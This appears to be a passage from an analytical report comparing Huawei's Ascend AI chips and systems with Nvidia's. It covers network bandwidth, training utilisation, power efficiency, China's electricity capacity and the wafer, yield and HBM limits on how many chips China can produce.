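In the published design, each chip has 72 lanes, of which 16 lead out of the rack. The other 56, if divided evenly, provide four lanes to each of the chip's 14 direct neighbours. If the Atlas 950 keeps these proportions, the link between two neighbours carries only about 56 GB/s. Two adjacent racks are connected by 128 lanes, so if all 64 chips in one rack send data to the next at once, each gets about 28 GB/s on the direct route. Huawei's routing can send some of the data through other chips and racks, which helps when those routes are free.

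A better measure would be bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half. Huawei does not publish it, according to Epoch AI.

### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD so far

Huawei planned to ship the full system in the fourth quarter of 2026. Li (2026), in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*, reported that Huawei would first show it publicly in Shanghai in July 2026. The machine on show had 1,024 chips, according to 陶 (2026) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, on the Chinese technology site IT168. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives the same number for the machine at an October conference in Jinan.

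In the UB-Mesh design, one pod has 1,024 chips, so a machine of that size does not test the switches needed to join eight pods. Huawei said in September that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, but TechNode does not give their size. None of these reports describes a full 8,192-chip machine in operation or gives a measured result for one.

Xu's claim that the SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next system is arithmetically about right. At FP4, 8,192 Ascend 950s have about 6.5 times the peak of 72 Rubins. But they fill 128 racks, not counting the switches between pods, while the Rubins fill one. Per rack, Nvidia's system is about 20 times as powerful. Xu's figure compares one domain with another, and the number of chips in a domain is a design choice. Google, for example, connects 9,216 of its own chips in one system, over a network whose speed also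 depends on where the chips are.

Huawei's latest system, the Ascend 960 supernode presented in September 2026, has 4,096 chips, fewer than the 15,488 that its 2025 roadmap listed for the Atlas 960 SuperPoD. Each chip has twice the throughput of an Ascend 950, so the system matches the FP8 peak of 8,192 Ascend 950s. A large domain requires a lot of equipment. Huawei says its new optical units replace 40,000 conventional optical modules in this system, or about ten per AI chip.

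### Which workloads suit a large domain

How much a hierarchical network slows a model down depends on how developers divide the model among the chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold part of every layer and combine their results after each layer. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model, and the groups exchange results only once per training step. Liao and colleagues analysed a Huawei model with about 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and found that tensor parallelism and the similar practice of splitting long texts among chips produced 97 percent of the traffic, while data parallelism produced 1.3 percent.

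If software puts each tensor-parallel group inside one rack, most data never crosses the slower parts of the network. This is why the hierarchical design trained models at 93 to 96 percent of the speed of a non-blocking network in Huawei's simulations. Weaker chips make such placement harder, because it takes more of them to compute a layer in a given time. Very long texts also cause some of the heavy traffic to leave the rack.

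Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, choosing eight of 256 experts in each layer. In expert parallelism, developers spread the experts over many chips. Each chip then stores and reads fewer parameters and can use each parameter for more tokens at a time, which suits individually weak chips. But any chip may have to send tokens to any other, so it is hard to keep the traffic local.

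Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 910C chips in a CloudMatrix 384. They used 160 of them to generate answers, with one expert on each of their 320 dies. Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second, against 2,172 for an H100 running the open-source program SGLang. When reading prompts, the 910C processed 5,655 tokens per second and the H100 processed 6,288. In both tasks the 910C reached about 90 percent of the H100's speed, although it has only about 76 percent of the H100's peak 8-bit throughput.

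The network helped, because collecting the experts' results across 256 dies took 149 microseconds, compared with 360 on 256 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Memory probably helped generation too, because the 910C has 96 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth. These are Huawei's own tests, and the Nvidia chips in them sat in ordinary servers with slower links between them. The results show that a large domain works well for this kind of model, but the tests did not include Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

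Even CloudMatrix's non-blocking network slows down as experts are spread across more dies. Each die could send tokens to experts at 71 GB/s with eight dies but only 54 GB/s with 256. An 8,192-chip hierarchy could slow down more. Expert traffic made up only 1.5 percent of total traffic in Liao and colleagues' analysis, so their simulations may be too optimistic for newer models with hundreds of experts.

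### Effective compute

Effective compute takes utilisation into account:

effective compute = peak throughput × utilisation

Developers usually estimate that training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. They then divide the rate at which the system completes these operations by its peak rate. Repeated calculations do not count as useful work.

Three papers give measurements for Ascend chips. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Zhejiang University and Huawei, describes training two models on 910Cs. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports the training of Huawei's 718-billion-parameter model of the same name. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), on a related Huawei model, gives only a relative figure, a 35 percent increase in utilisation from better software. For Nvidia, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports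 speeds with Nvidia's training software, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a training run on B300s.

| Chips | Model | Useful operations per chip, trillion per second | Utilisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 Ascend 910Cs | 7 billion parameters, no experts | 339 | 48% at 16 bits | Sun and colleagues |
| 384 Ascend 910Cs | 505 billion, mixture of experts | 135 | 19% at 16 bits | Sun and colleagues |
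| About 6,000 Ascend chips | 718 billion, mixture of experts | – | 30% | *Pangu Ultra MoE* |
| 1,024 Nvidia H100s | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion, mixture of experts | 368 | 19% at FP8 | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| Nvidia GB200 system | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,048 | 23% at FP8 | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| Nvidia B300s | Beam | about 470 | 21% at 16 bits | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

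The two large mixture-of-experts runs on the 910C and the GB200 show how utilisation can widen a gap. The B200 has a peak of 4,500 trillion operations per second at FP8. The 910C has to train at 16 bits, where its peak is 780 trillion, so the gap in usable peak is 5.8 times. Nvidia's chip achieved 23 percent of its peak. Huawei's achieved 17 percent of 780 trillion (Sun and colleagues get 19 percent because they use a lower peak of about 706 trillion). Therefore:

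effective gap = 5.8 × (23 ÷ 17) ≈ 7.8

Sun and colleagues used 384 Huawei chips, the same number as in a CloudMatrix, which together delivered 52 quadrillion useful operations per second. A 72-chip GB200 rack would deliver 75 quadrillion at the speed measured on the GB200. The Huawei system thus did about 30 percent less useful work despite having 1.8 times the rack's FP16 peak, partly because it lacks FP8 and partly because its utilisation was lower.

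The models were not identical, and Sun and colleagues' run was a demonstration that repeated many calculations to save memory. If a CloudMatrix reached the 30 percent that Huawei achieved with Pangu Ultra MoE, it would deliver 80 to 90 quadrillion operations per second, slightly more than Nvidia's rack. It would still occupy 16 racks and, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* in Tom's Hardware, use nearly four times the power.

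Utilisation can be low on Nvidia chips too. The Beam run achieved 21 percent on some of Nvidia's best chips, or 18 percent counting the slow periods after restarts. These figures vary too much between projects to justify a fixed discount for every Ascend chip.

### CANN and CUDA

Much of the variation comes from software. CANN, which Huawei first released in 2018, connects programming frameworks such as PyTorch to Ascend chips, as CUDA does for Nvidia's. It includes a driver, a runtime that schedules work, and libraries of kernels, which are ready-made routines for operations such as matrix multiplication. If a model needs an operation that has no well-tuned kernel, developers have to write one or accept a slower run.

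Huawei's kernels for the most common operations are already good. Zuo and colleagues found that they reached 77 to 83 percent of peak performance on 8-bit matrix multiplication. On a central part of DeepSeek's models, Huawei's kernel reached 65 percent of the 910C's peak, compared with 67 percent of the H800's peak for DeepSeek's kernel.

More of the loss comes from coordinating thousands of operations. In the 505-billion-parameter run, the chips spent 31 percent of the time waiting for communication, mostly to and from the model's experts, and another 3.5 percent idle. Eliminating the waiting and idle time would have raised utilisation only from 19 to about 29 percent, so the computation itself could also have been more efficient.

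Better software has greatly increased the utilisation of Ascend hardware. Sun and colleagues raised it from 36 to 48 percent on their smaller model by replacing the training software while using the same number of chips. Huawei's team raised it from 19 to 30 percent for Pangu Ultra MoE, though the 30 percent figure also comes from a larger cluster.

Epoch AI still considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and DeepSeek once abandoned an attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from its customers. Leading AI companies find bottlenecks when they push its chips to their limits, and Nvidia then fixes them in its software or its next chip. Chinese companies could do the same for Huawei. Their compute shortage gives them a strong reason to get more out of each chip, and export controls leave them fewer alternatives to Huawei.

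Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek on running its V4 model before the model's release in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access for optimisation. DeepSeek also plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. But according to The Straits Times, leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips, so Huawei gets less of the experience it needs to improve its training software.

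Huawei has also made CANN open source, which lets outside developers fix problems themselves. Tom's Hardware reports more than four million CANN developers, while the IT168 article reports about 3,500 active each month in the open-source project. The smaller number is probably a better guide to how many people are improving the software.

Higher utilisation can close only part of the gap. If Nvidia's chips average 40 percent utilisation and Huawei's 30 percent, the 25-fold gap in peak output for 2026 becomes a 33-fold gap in effective compute. If better software raised Huawei's utilisation to match Nvidia's, the gap would return to 25-fold. Even if Huawei's chips reached 100 percent while Nvidia's stayed at 40, Nvidia's output would still provide ten times as much effective compute.

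## Performance per watt and China's electricity supply

Joining many weaker chips takes more electricity as well as more equipment. Performance per watt is the number of operations per second that hardware can do for each watt it draws. A watt is one joule per second, so this is also the number of operations per joule.

Performance per watt depends on how much equipment the calculation includes. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* lists a power draw of 700 watts for Nvidia's H100 and 1,200 for each chip in the GB200 rack. At FP16, the H100 alone does about 1.4 trillion operations per joule. But a working server also needs CPUs, network cards, fans and power supplies. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, or 1,275 watts per chip, which lowers the figure to 0.78 trillion.

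A data centre also uses power for cooling and lighting. Operators track this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power a whole site draws divided by the power its computing equipment draws. At a PUE of 1.3, the H100 server's 0.78 trillion operations per joule falls to 0.60 trillion for the whole site. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Rubin rack can run on coolant at 45°C, so a data centre built for it could do without chillers. That would lower the PUE and make the site more efficient without changing the chip.

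Most published power figures are maximums. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* puts average power use at more than 80 percent of the maximum for AI training and 50 to 60 percent for ordinary cloud computing, so calculations from maximum ratings somewhat overstate consumption.

### What CloudMatrix pays per operation

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists 559 kW for Huawei's 384-chip system and 145 kW for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, including their networks. Peak FP16 throughput is 300 and 180 quadrillion operations per second. Therefore:

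penalty per operation = (559 ÷ 145) ÷ (300 ÷ 180) = 3.86 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 2.3

Including its share of the power used by other equipment, each Ascend 910C uses 72 percent as much power as a B200 in Nvidia's rack but provides 31 percent of the throughput.

The penalty is slightly uncertain because its inputs are. Published FP16 rates for the B200 range from 2,250 to 2,500 trillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware uses the higher rate, and using the lower one reduces the penalty to 2.1. The power figures come from SemiAnalysis, whose *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) now gives 4.1 times the power and a penalty of 2.5.

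The power penalty depends more on the workload. Per unit of memory bandwidth, CloudMatrix uses only 1.8 times as much power as Nvidia's rack, so the penalty is smaller when a model is generating text. It rises to 4.6 times for a developer who could train at FP8 on Nvidia's chips, doubling their throughput, but has to use 16 bits on the 910C. Low utilisation also adds to the penalty. At the useful speeds estimated earlier from Sun and colleagues' training run (52 quadrillion operations per second, against 75 quadrillion for a GB200 rack), Huawei's system would use 5.6 times as much energy per useful operation if both drew full power.

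### The Ascend 950 and Rubin

Huawei's newer systems do not reduce the penalty. Its *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists a liquid-cooled rack of 64 Ascend 950DTs that uses about 100 kW. Its *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* gives a maximum of 14.5 kW for an air-cooled server with eight 950DTs.

Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists 190 to 230 kW per Rubin rack, depending on the power setting. Nvidia doesn't publish a figure for this, and Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Guide* traces both numbers to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. The table uses 2,500 trillion operations per second at FP16 for each B200, with the rate doubling at each shorter format, and 35,000 trillion at FP4 for each Rubin.

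| System | Power, kW | kW per AI chip | FP16, trillion operations per joule | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia server, 8 H100s | 10.2 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 1.55 | – |
| Nvidia GB200 rack, 72 B200s | 145 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 2.48 | 4.97 |
| Nvidia Rubin rack, 72 Rubins | 190 to 230 | 2.6 to 3.2 | – | – | 11.0 to 13.3 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix, 384 910Cs | 559 | 1.46 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Huawei Atlas 950 rack, 64 950DTs | about 100 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
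| Huawei Atlas 650E, 8 950DTs | 14.5 | 1.81 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.86 |

At FP16, the Atlas 950 rack does little more than half as many operations per joule as CloudMatrix. Some of the gap may come from comparing Huawei's own power rating, which customers use to plan their power supply, with an outside estimate. But the 950 also has less FP16 throughput than the 910C, while its faster links, CPUs and memory still need power. Huawei's customers gain mainly from the new number formats. Those who move from 16 bits on CloudMatrix to 8 bits on the Atlas 950 get about 10 percent more operations per joule.

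The GB200 rack does between 4.0 and 4.4 times as many operations per joule as the Atlas 950 in every number format. The comparison between the two air-cooled servers is cleaner because both power figures are the manufacturers' maximums. Nvidia's H100 server, a design from 2022, does 3.5 times as many FP8 operations per joule as Huawei's server from 2026.

Multiplying the CloudMatrix penalty by 5.4, Epoch AI's figure for the ratio of Rubin's performance per megawatt to Blackwell's, would not update it correctly, because the 5.4 comes from a test of a finished model and not from peak throughput. The cloud company CoreWeave measured how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 produced per megawatt on a Rubin rack, and Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with their own for Blackwell. At speeds of up to 100 tokens per second for each user, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as a rack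 of B300s, and at 200 it produced about four times as many. The ratio rose to 5.4 only at 300 tokens per second, which the B300 rack could barely reach. Nvidia advertises a tenfold gain, which compares Rubin with a GB200 rack running software from 2025.

Rubin's peak FP4 operations per joule are 2.2 to 2.7 times the GB200 rack's and about 10 to 12 times the Atlas 950's. The higher ratio in each case uses the lower of Kuo's two power figures.

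### The penalty in gigawatts

A CloudMatrix has the FP16 throughput of 303 H100s, so it uses 1.84 kW per H100-equivalent. If all 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 ran at that efficiency, they would draw:

880,000 × 1.84 kW ≈ 1.6 GW

The same compute would draw 0.7 GW at the GB200's efficiency, so inefficiency would cost China about 0.9 GW.

That figure is probably too low, because most of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950s. At 1.46 kW for each of the 430,000 910Cs and 1.56 kW for each of the 1.07 million 950s, the total is 2.3 GW. This may be slightly too high, because about 750,000 of the 950s are the PR version, which has slower memory, and TrendForce reports that a card with one 950PR uses 600 watts, not counting the rest of the server. The 2.3 GW of equipment would need about 3 GW from the grid at a PUE of 1.3.

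China's generating capacity grew from 3,750 GW at the end of October 2025 (Xinhua, *China's installed power capacity up 17.3% by October end*, 2025) to 4,160 GW a year later (Xinhua, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*, 2026). A year's output of Huawei's chips would need 0.7 percent of the roughly 410 GW added.

Nameplate capacity overstates China's position, though, because solar panels produce nothing at night and data centres run around the clock. Wind and solar made up 80 percent of the 550 GW that China added in 2025, according to China Electricity Council data (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026, *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*). The council forecast more than 400 GW of new capacity for 2026, but only about 100 GW of new effective capacity (Liao, 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). Huawei's chips would use about 3 percent of that effective capacity.

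Drawing 3 GW all year, the chips would use 26 TWh. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects China's electricity demand to grow by about 520 TWh a year until 2030. The chips would therefore account for 5 percent of one year's growth.

American additions are much smaller. Developers added 53 GW of large power plants and batteries in 2025 and planned 86 GW for 2026, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Batteries, which store power but do not generate it, make up 28 percent of the planned total. The IEA expects American demand to grow by about 420 TWh over five years, less than China's growth in one year.

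### Does cheap power make up for inefficient chips?

Patel and colleagues argue that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints", and that Huawei can therefore use a design that consumes far more electricity than Nvidia's. This works only if China has spare power, the extra power is cheap compared with the chips, and Huawei can make enough chips to use it.

China seems to have power to spare at today's volumes. The electricity council expected peak demand in 2026 to grow by about as much as effective capacity, so new plants alone would not create a surplus. But existing plants have some slack. They ran for an average of 2,406 hours from January to October, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Part of the fall is due to the growing share of wind and solar, which run for fewer hours than coal plants.

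The extra electricity also costs little compared with the hardware. Tom's Hardware reports 2025 electricity prices of $56 per MWh in some Chinese regions. At that price, a CloudMatrix running at full power all year would use about $270,000 of electricity before cooling, or 3 percent of the system's reported price of $8.2 million. If it were as efficient as Nvidia's rack, its owner would save about $160,000 a year.

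Chinese technology companies complained to regulators about the cost of running domestic chips, and local governments responded by cutting power bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres, according to Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025). Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry* cites experts who estimate that Chinese chips use 30 to 50 percent more electricity per token than Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market. Data centres with foreign chips do not qualify for the discount, so the subsidy also steers customers away from Nvidia.

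The argument fails if people take it to mean that power can replace chips. A country needs both:

compute it can run = the smaller of (chips × performance per chip) and (power × performance per watt)

The number of chips limits China's AI compute. If Huawei's customers had 10 GW available for their 2026 purchases instead of 3 GW, they would still have 1.5 million chips. Spare power could help slightly by letting them run chips at higher clock speeds or keep old, inefficient ones in service for longer. But matching Nvidia's output would still take about 37 million more of Huawei's current chips.

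### Why efficiency matters more to American builders

In the United States, power is often the limiting side of that formula, at least at a particular site. With 100 MW for computing equipment, a company can run about 500 quintillion FP4 operations per second on GB200 racks, or 1,100 to 1,300 quintillion on Rubin racks. The same supply would support 114 quintillion on Huawei's Atlas 950. A company that can't get a larger grid connection can therefore more than double its compute by choosing Rubin over GB200. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* makes this case to customers, and Nvidia benefits because each increase in efficiency gives customers a reason to replace chips they already own.

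Bypassing the grid is slow and expensive. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* found that American developers facing long waits for a grid connection were planning their own gas-fired plants, but that only about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building. To supply a data centre reliably, developers have to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it needs. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose 70 percent in 2025. Even with more grid connections, American companies would still be limited by a shortage of HBM, which the IEA expects to last through at least the end of 2027.

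### When power could become the limit in China

Chinese data centres could run short of power locally long before the country does. The electricity council expected supply to be tight at summer peaks in some provinces in the southwest, centre and east, but expected transfers from other provinces to cover most of the shortfall. Developers can avoid much of this by building where power is plentiful. Inner Mongolia, one of the regions offering subsidies, exported more than 100 TWh of electricity, net of imports, in 2025, nearly four times what Huawei's 2026 chips would use in a year.

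Inefficient chips produce more heat for the same work, which increases the electricity needed for cooling. Chinese authorities have pushed data centres to lower their power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* describes financial support for this in Beijing and data centres that Guangdong has moved under the sea to reduce the need for cooling. It also cites projections that all of China's data centres will use 400 to 600 TWh in 2030. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast of 950 TWh for data centres worldwide.

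China's chip production would have to grow enormously before electricity became a national constraint. If Huawei made as much compute as the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, the chips would draw 60 GW at the average efficiency of Huawei's current chips, or 78 GW with cooling and other overheads. That is more than three quarters of the effective generating capacity China adds in a year, and a second year of the same output would need another 78 GW. At the GB200's efficiency, the same compute would need about 24 GW, including overheads.

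## What limits the number of AI chips China can make

China has enough electricity to run many more AI chips than its factories can make. Making one takes three kinds of company: a foundry that prints the logic dies, a memory maker that produces the HBM stacks, and a packaging company that joins them into a finished chip. Each stage turns out some defective parts, and the part in shortest supply determines how many chips a country can finish. For a chip with HBM:

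finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ logic dies per chip) and (good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The number of good logic dies depends on the foundry:

good logic dies = wafer starts × dies per wafer × die yield

A wafer start is one silicon disc, usually 300 mm across, entering production. The number of dies that fit on it is roughly:

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

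Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. By this formula, a wafer holds about 80 of the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, or 143 of the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950.

Suppose SMIC starts 20,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950DT and 35 percent of the dies work. It gets 12 million good dies a year, enough for 6 million chips with two dies each. For the memory, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. The 96 GB version of the 950DT uses four stacks, so 2 million of the right size would be enough for 500,000 chips. If 80 percent of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, then:

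finished chips = 0.8 × the smaller of (12 million ÷ 2) and (2 million ÷ 4) = 0.8 × 500,000 = 400,000

In this example, more logic wafers would not increase output, because SMIC could supply all the dies Huawei needs with about 1,700 wafers a month. Doubling the HBM supply would double output. Raising the packaging yield from 80 to 90 percent would produce 12.5 percent more chips from the same HBM, because a failed package usually wastes the memory inside it.

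### How many logic dies work

Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get larger, as in Epoch AI's phone-chip example. Doubling the area squares the yield, so if 60 percent of dies work at one size, 36 percent work at twice that size.

Reported yields for Huawei's AI chips range from 20 to 50 percent. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) cites Reuters' sources, who put the 910C's yield at 20 percent in November 2024, and mentions a reported 50 percent for the older 910B. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40 percent. According to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, this made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60 percent.

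These figures come from unnamed people in the industry and may not all measure the same thing. The 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two of the same kind, so the die yield cannot have been 50 and 20 percent at the same time. The 910C figure may include packaging losses. TSMC also made many of the 910C's dies, so the chip's overall yield might not reflect SMIC's process.

The table assumes each figure is a die yield for the 910C and shows the yield the smaller 950 die would have at the same defect density. The last two columns show how many chips could be made with the logic dies from one wafer, before packaging losses.

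| 910C die yield | Basis | Implied 950 die yield | 910Cs per wafer | 950s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Epoch AI's phone-chip example | 35% | 7 | 25 |
| 20% | Reuters, November 2024 | 38% | 8 | 27 |
| 40% | Financial Times, February 2025 | 58% | 16 | 41 |
| 60% | Huawei's reported target | 74% | 24 | 53 |

The 950's smaller die helps most when yields are low. A wafer supplies 3.4 times as many 950s as 910Cs when the 910C yield is 20 percent, but only 2.2 times as many when it is 60 percent. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes smaller dies, advanced packaging and more SMIC wafers as a way China could get around the limits of its manufacturing process.

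### How many wafers SMIC can process

Export controls slow SMIC's expansion but do not stop it. The company has no access to the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and makes defects more likely. Patel and colleagues note that one of these older machines, ASML's NXT:1980, can make 7 nm chips and that some SMIC plants are still allowed to buy it. Chinese companies have also stockpiled equipment, partly because Japan and the Netherlands have often adopted American restrictions months late or not at all.

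Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculate that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. That figure makes sense only as a yearly total, though they describe it as monthly, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million 910C dies even if every die works. At a 40 percent yield, 20,000 wafers a month would provide 7.7 million good dies a year. They concluded that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips by the end of 2025.

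Other estimates of capacity are much lower. Nikkei's sources put China's output at 7 nm and 5 nm below 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025. Tom's Hardware takes the UBS figure to include less advanced processes, starting at 28 nm, in which case capacity at 7 nm alone would be smaller.

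China is adding capacity, but it is unclear how much of it works yet. In August 2025, TrendForce relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. Three new plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has reportedly started 7 nm production too, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, has said the company bought some key machines before it could get the supporting equipment, so they might not form working production lines this year.

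The disagreement matters because Huawei needs a substantial number of wafers. SMIC would need between 5,500 and 11,000 wafers a month to make all the dies for the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. The lower figure assumes the table's 40 percent yield for the 910C, and the higher one assumes its 18 percent yield. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 wafers a month, but it is 55 percent of Nikkei's 20,000.

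Huawei's phone chips use the same kind of production line as its AI chips. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about chip size and yield, making 10 million phone chips a year takes about 2,600 wafers a month. Huawei ships tens of millions of phones a year, and if 40 million of them had such a chip, they would use more than 10,000 wafers a month. Huawei's phone and AI chips could then take up almost all of China's advanced production capacity on Nikkei's figures, while SemiAnalysis's figures would leave plenty for other companies.

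Patel and colleagues think Huawei could make fewer phone chips if it wanted more AI chips. Rival phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still buy their chips from TSMC, so China would not run short of phones. But phone chips are currently better business for SMIC because their small dies have higher yields.

### Dies from TSMC and the stockpile of foreign memory

Chinese companies sold more AI chips in 2024 and 2025 than China could have made on its own, because Huawei had large stocks of foreign parts. In 2024 Huawei got around the ban on using TSMC by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that it received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way.

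That was enough to provide nearly all the logic dies for the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in those two years. By their estimates, it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two. Together these chips contain about 2 million dies, and making them would have taken about 2.5 million if Huawei lost a fifth in packaging. SMIC did supply some of the dies, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about the middle of 2026.

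China's AI chips also relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Companies had expected the rules for months, and Chinese buyers used the time to stock up. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in total, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung supplied 7 million of those in the few weeks between the announcement and the deadline.

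A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million chips, or 1.3 million after packaging losses of a fifth. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. At an 80 percent packaging yield, each finished 910C uses up ten stacks and each 910B, which has half the memory, uses up five. Epoch AI subtracts 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025:

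stacks left for 2026 = 10.4 million − 1.5 million − 6.1 million = 2.8 million

The remaining stockpile of memory would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI puts the figure at 430,000 because it thinks Huawei used some smuggled memory in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile unused. It expects the stockpile to run out by the end of 2026.

The stockpile also helps explain why Huawei would still make 910Cs in 2026. Most of it is 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, which is two generations older than HBM3E. The 96 GB version of the 950DT needs faster 24 GB stacks, so Huawei can't use the old stacks in it.

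China still gets some foreign HBM through smuggling. Some goes through companies in third countries, which attach it to cheap or non-functional chips that can legally enter China. Chinese companies then remove the memory and package it with their own processors. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM could be enough for about 80,000 950DTs in 2026, but calls the estimate highly speculative. It inferred the figure from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte.

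### Why CXMT makes so little HBM

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend mostly on CXMT for HBM. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, but it has used very little of its capacity for HBM. The estimates in the table come from *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026).

| End of year | All DRAM, wafers a month | HBM, wafers a month | HBM share |
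|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Because these are year-end rates, the 30,000 wafers a month planned for the end of 2026 will hardly affect that year's chip output. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from starting an HBM wafer to finishing the AI chip that uses it, so chips finished in 2026 depend on wafers started from about August 2025 to July 2026. If CXMT expanded steadily, it started an average of about 9,000 HBM wafers a month over that period.

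CXMT makes more money from ordinary memory than from HBM. A worldwide shortage has pushed up memory prices, and CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, at a higher margin. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing does not mention HBM. CXMT's plants in Hefei and Beijing are running at full capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, so for now the company can make more HBM only by making less of its other products.

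Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to shift more capacity to HBM anyway, because the state wants China to make its own AI chips. State investment funds own more than 30 percent of CXMT. YMTC, a Chinese flash memory maker, is also moving into DRAM and HBM, and a smaller company, XMC, has begun producing HBM. Epoch AI assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

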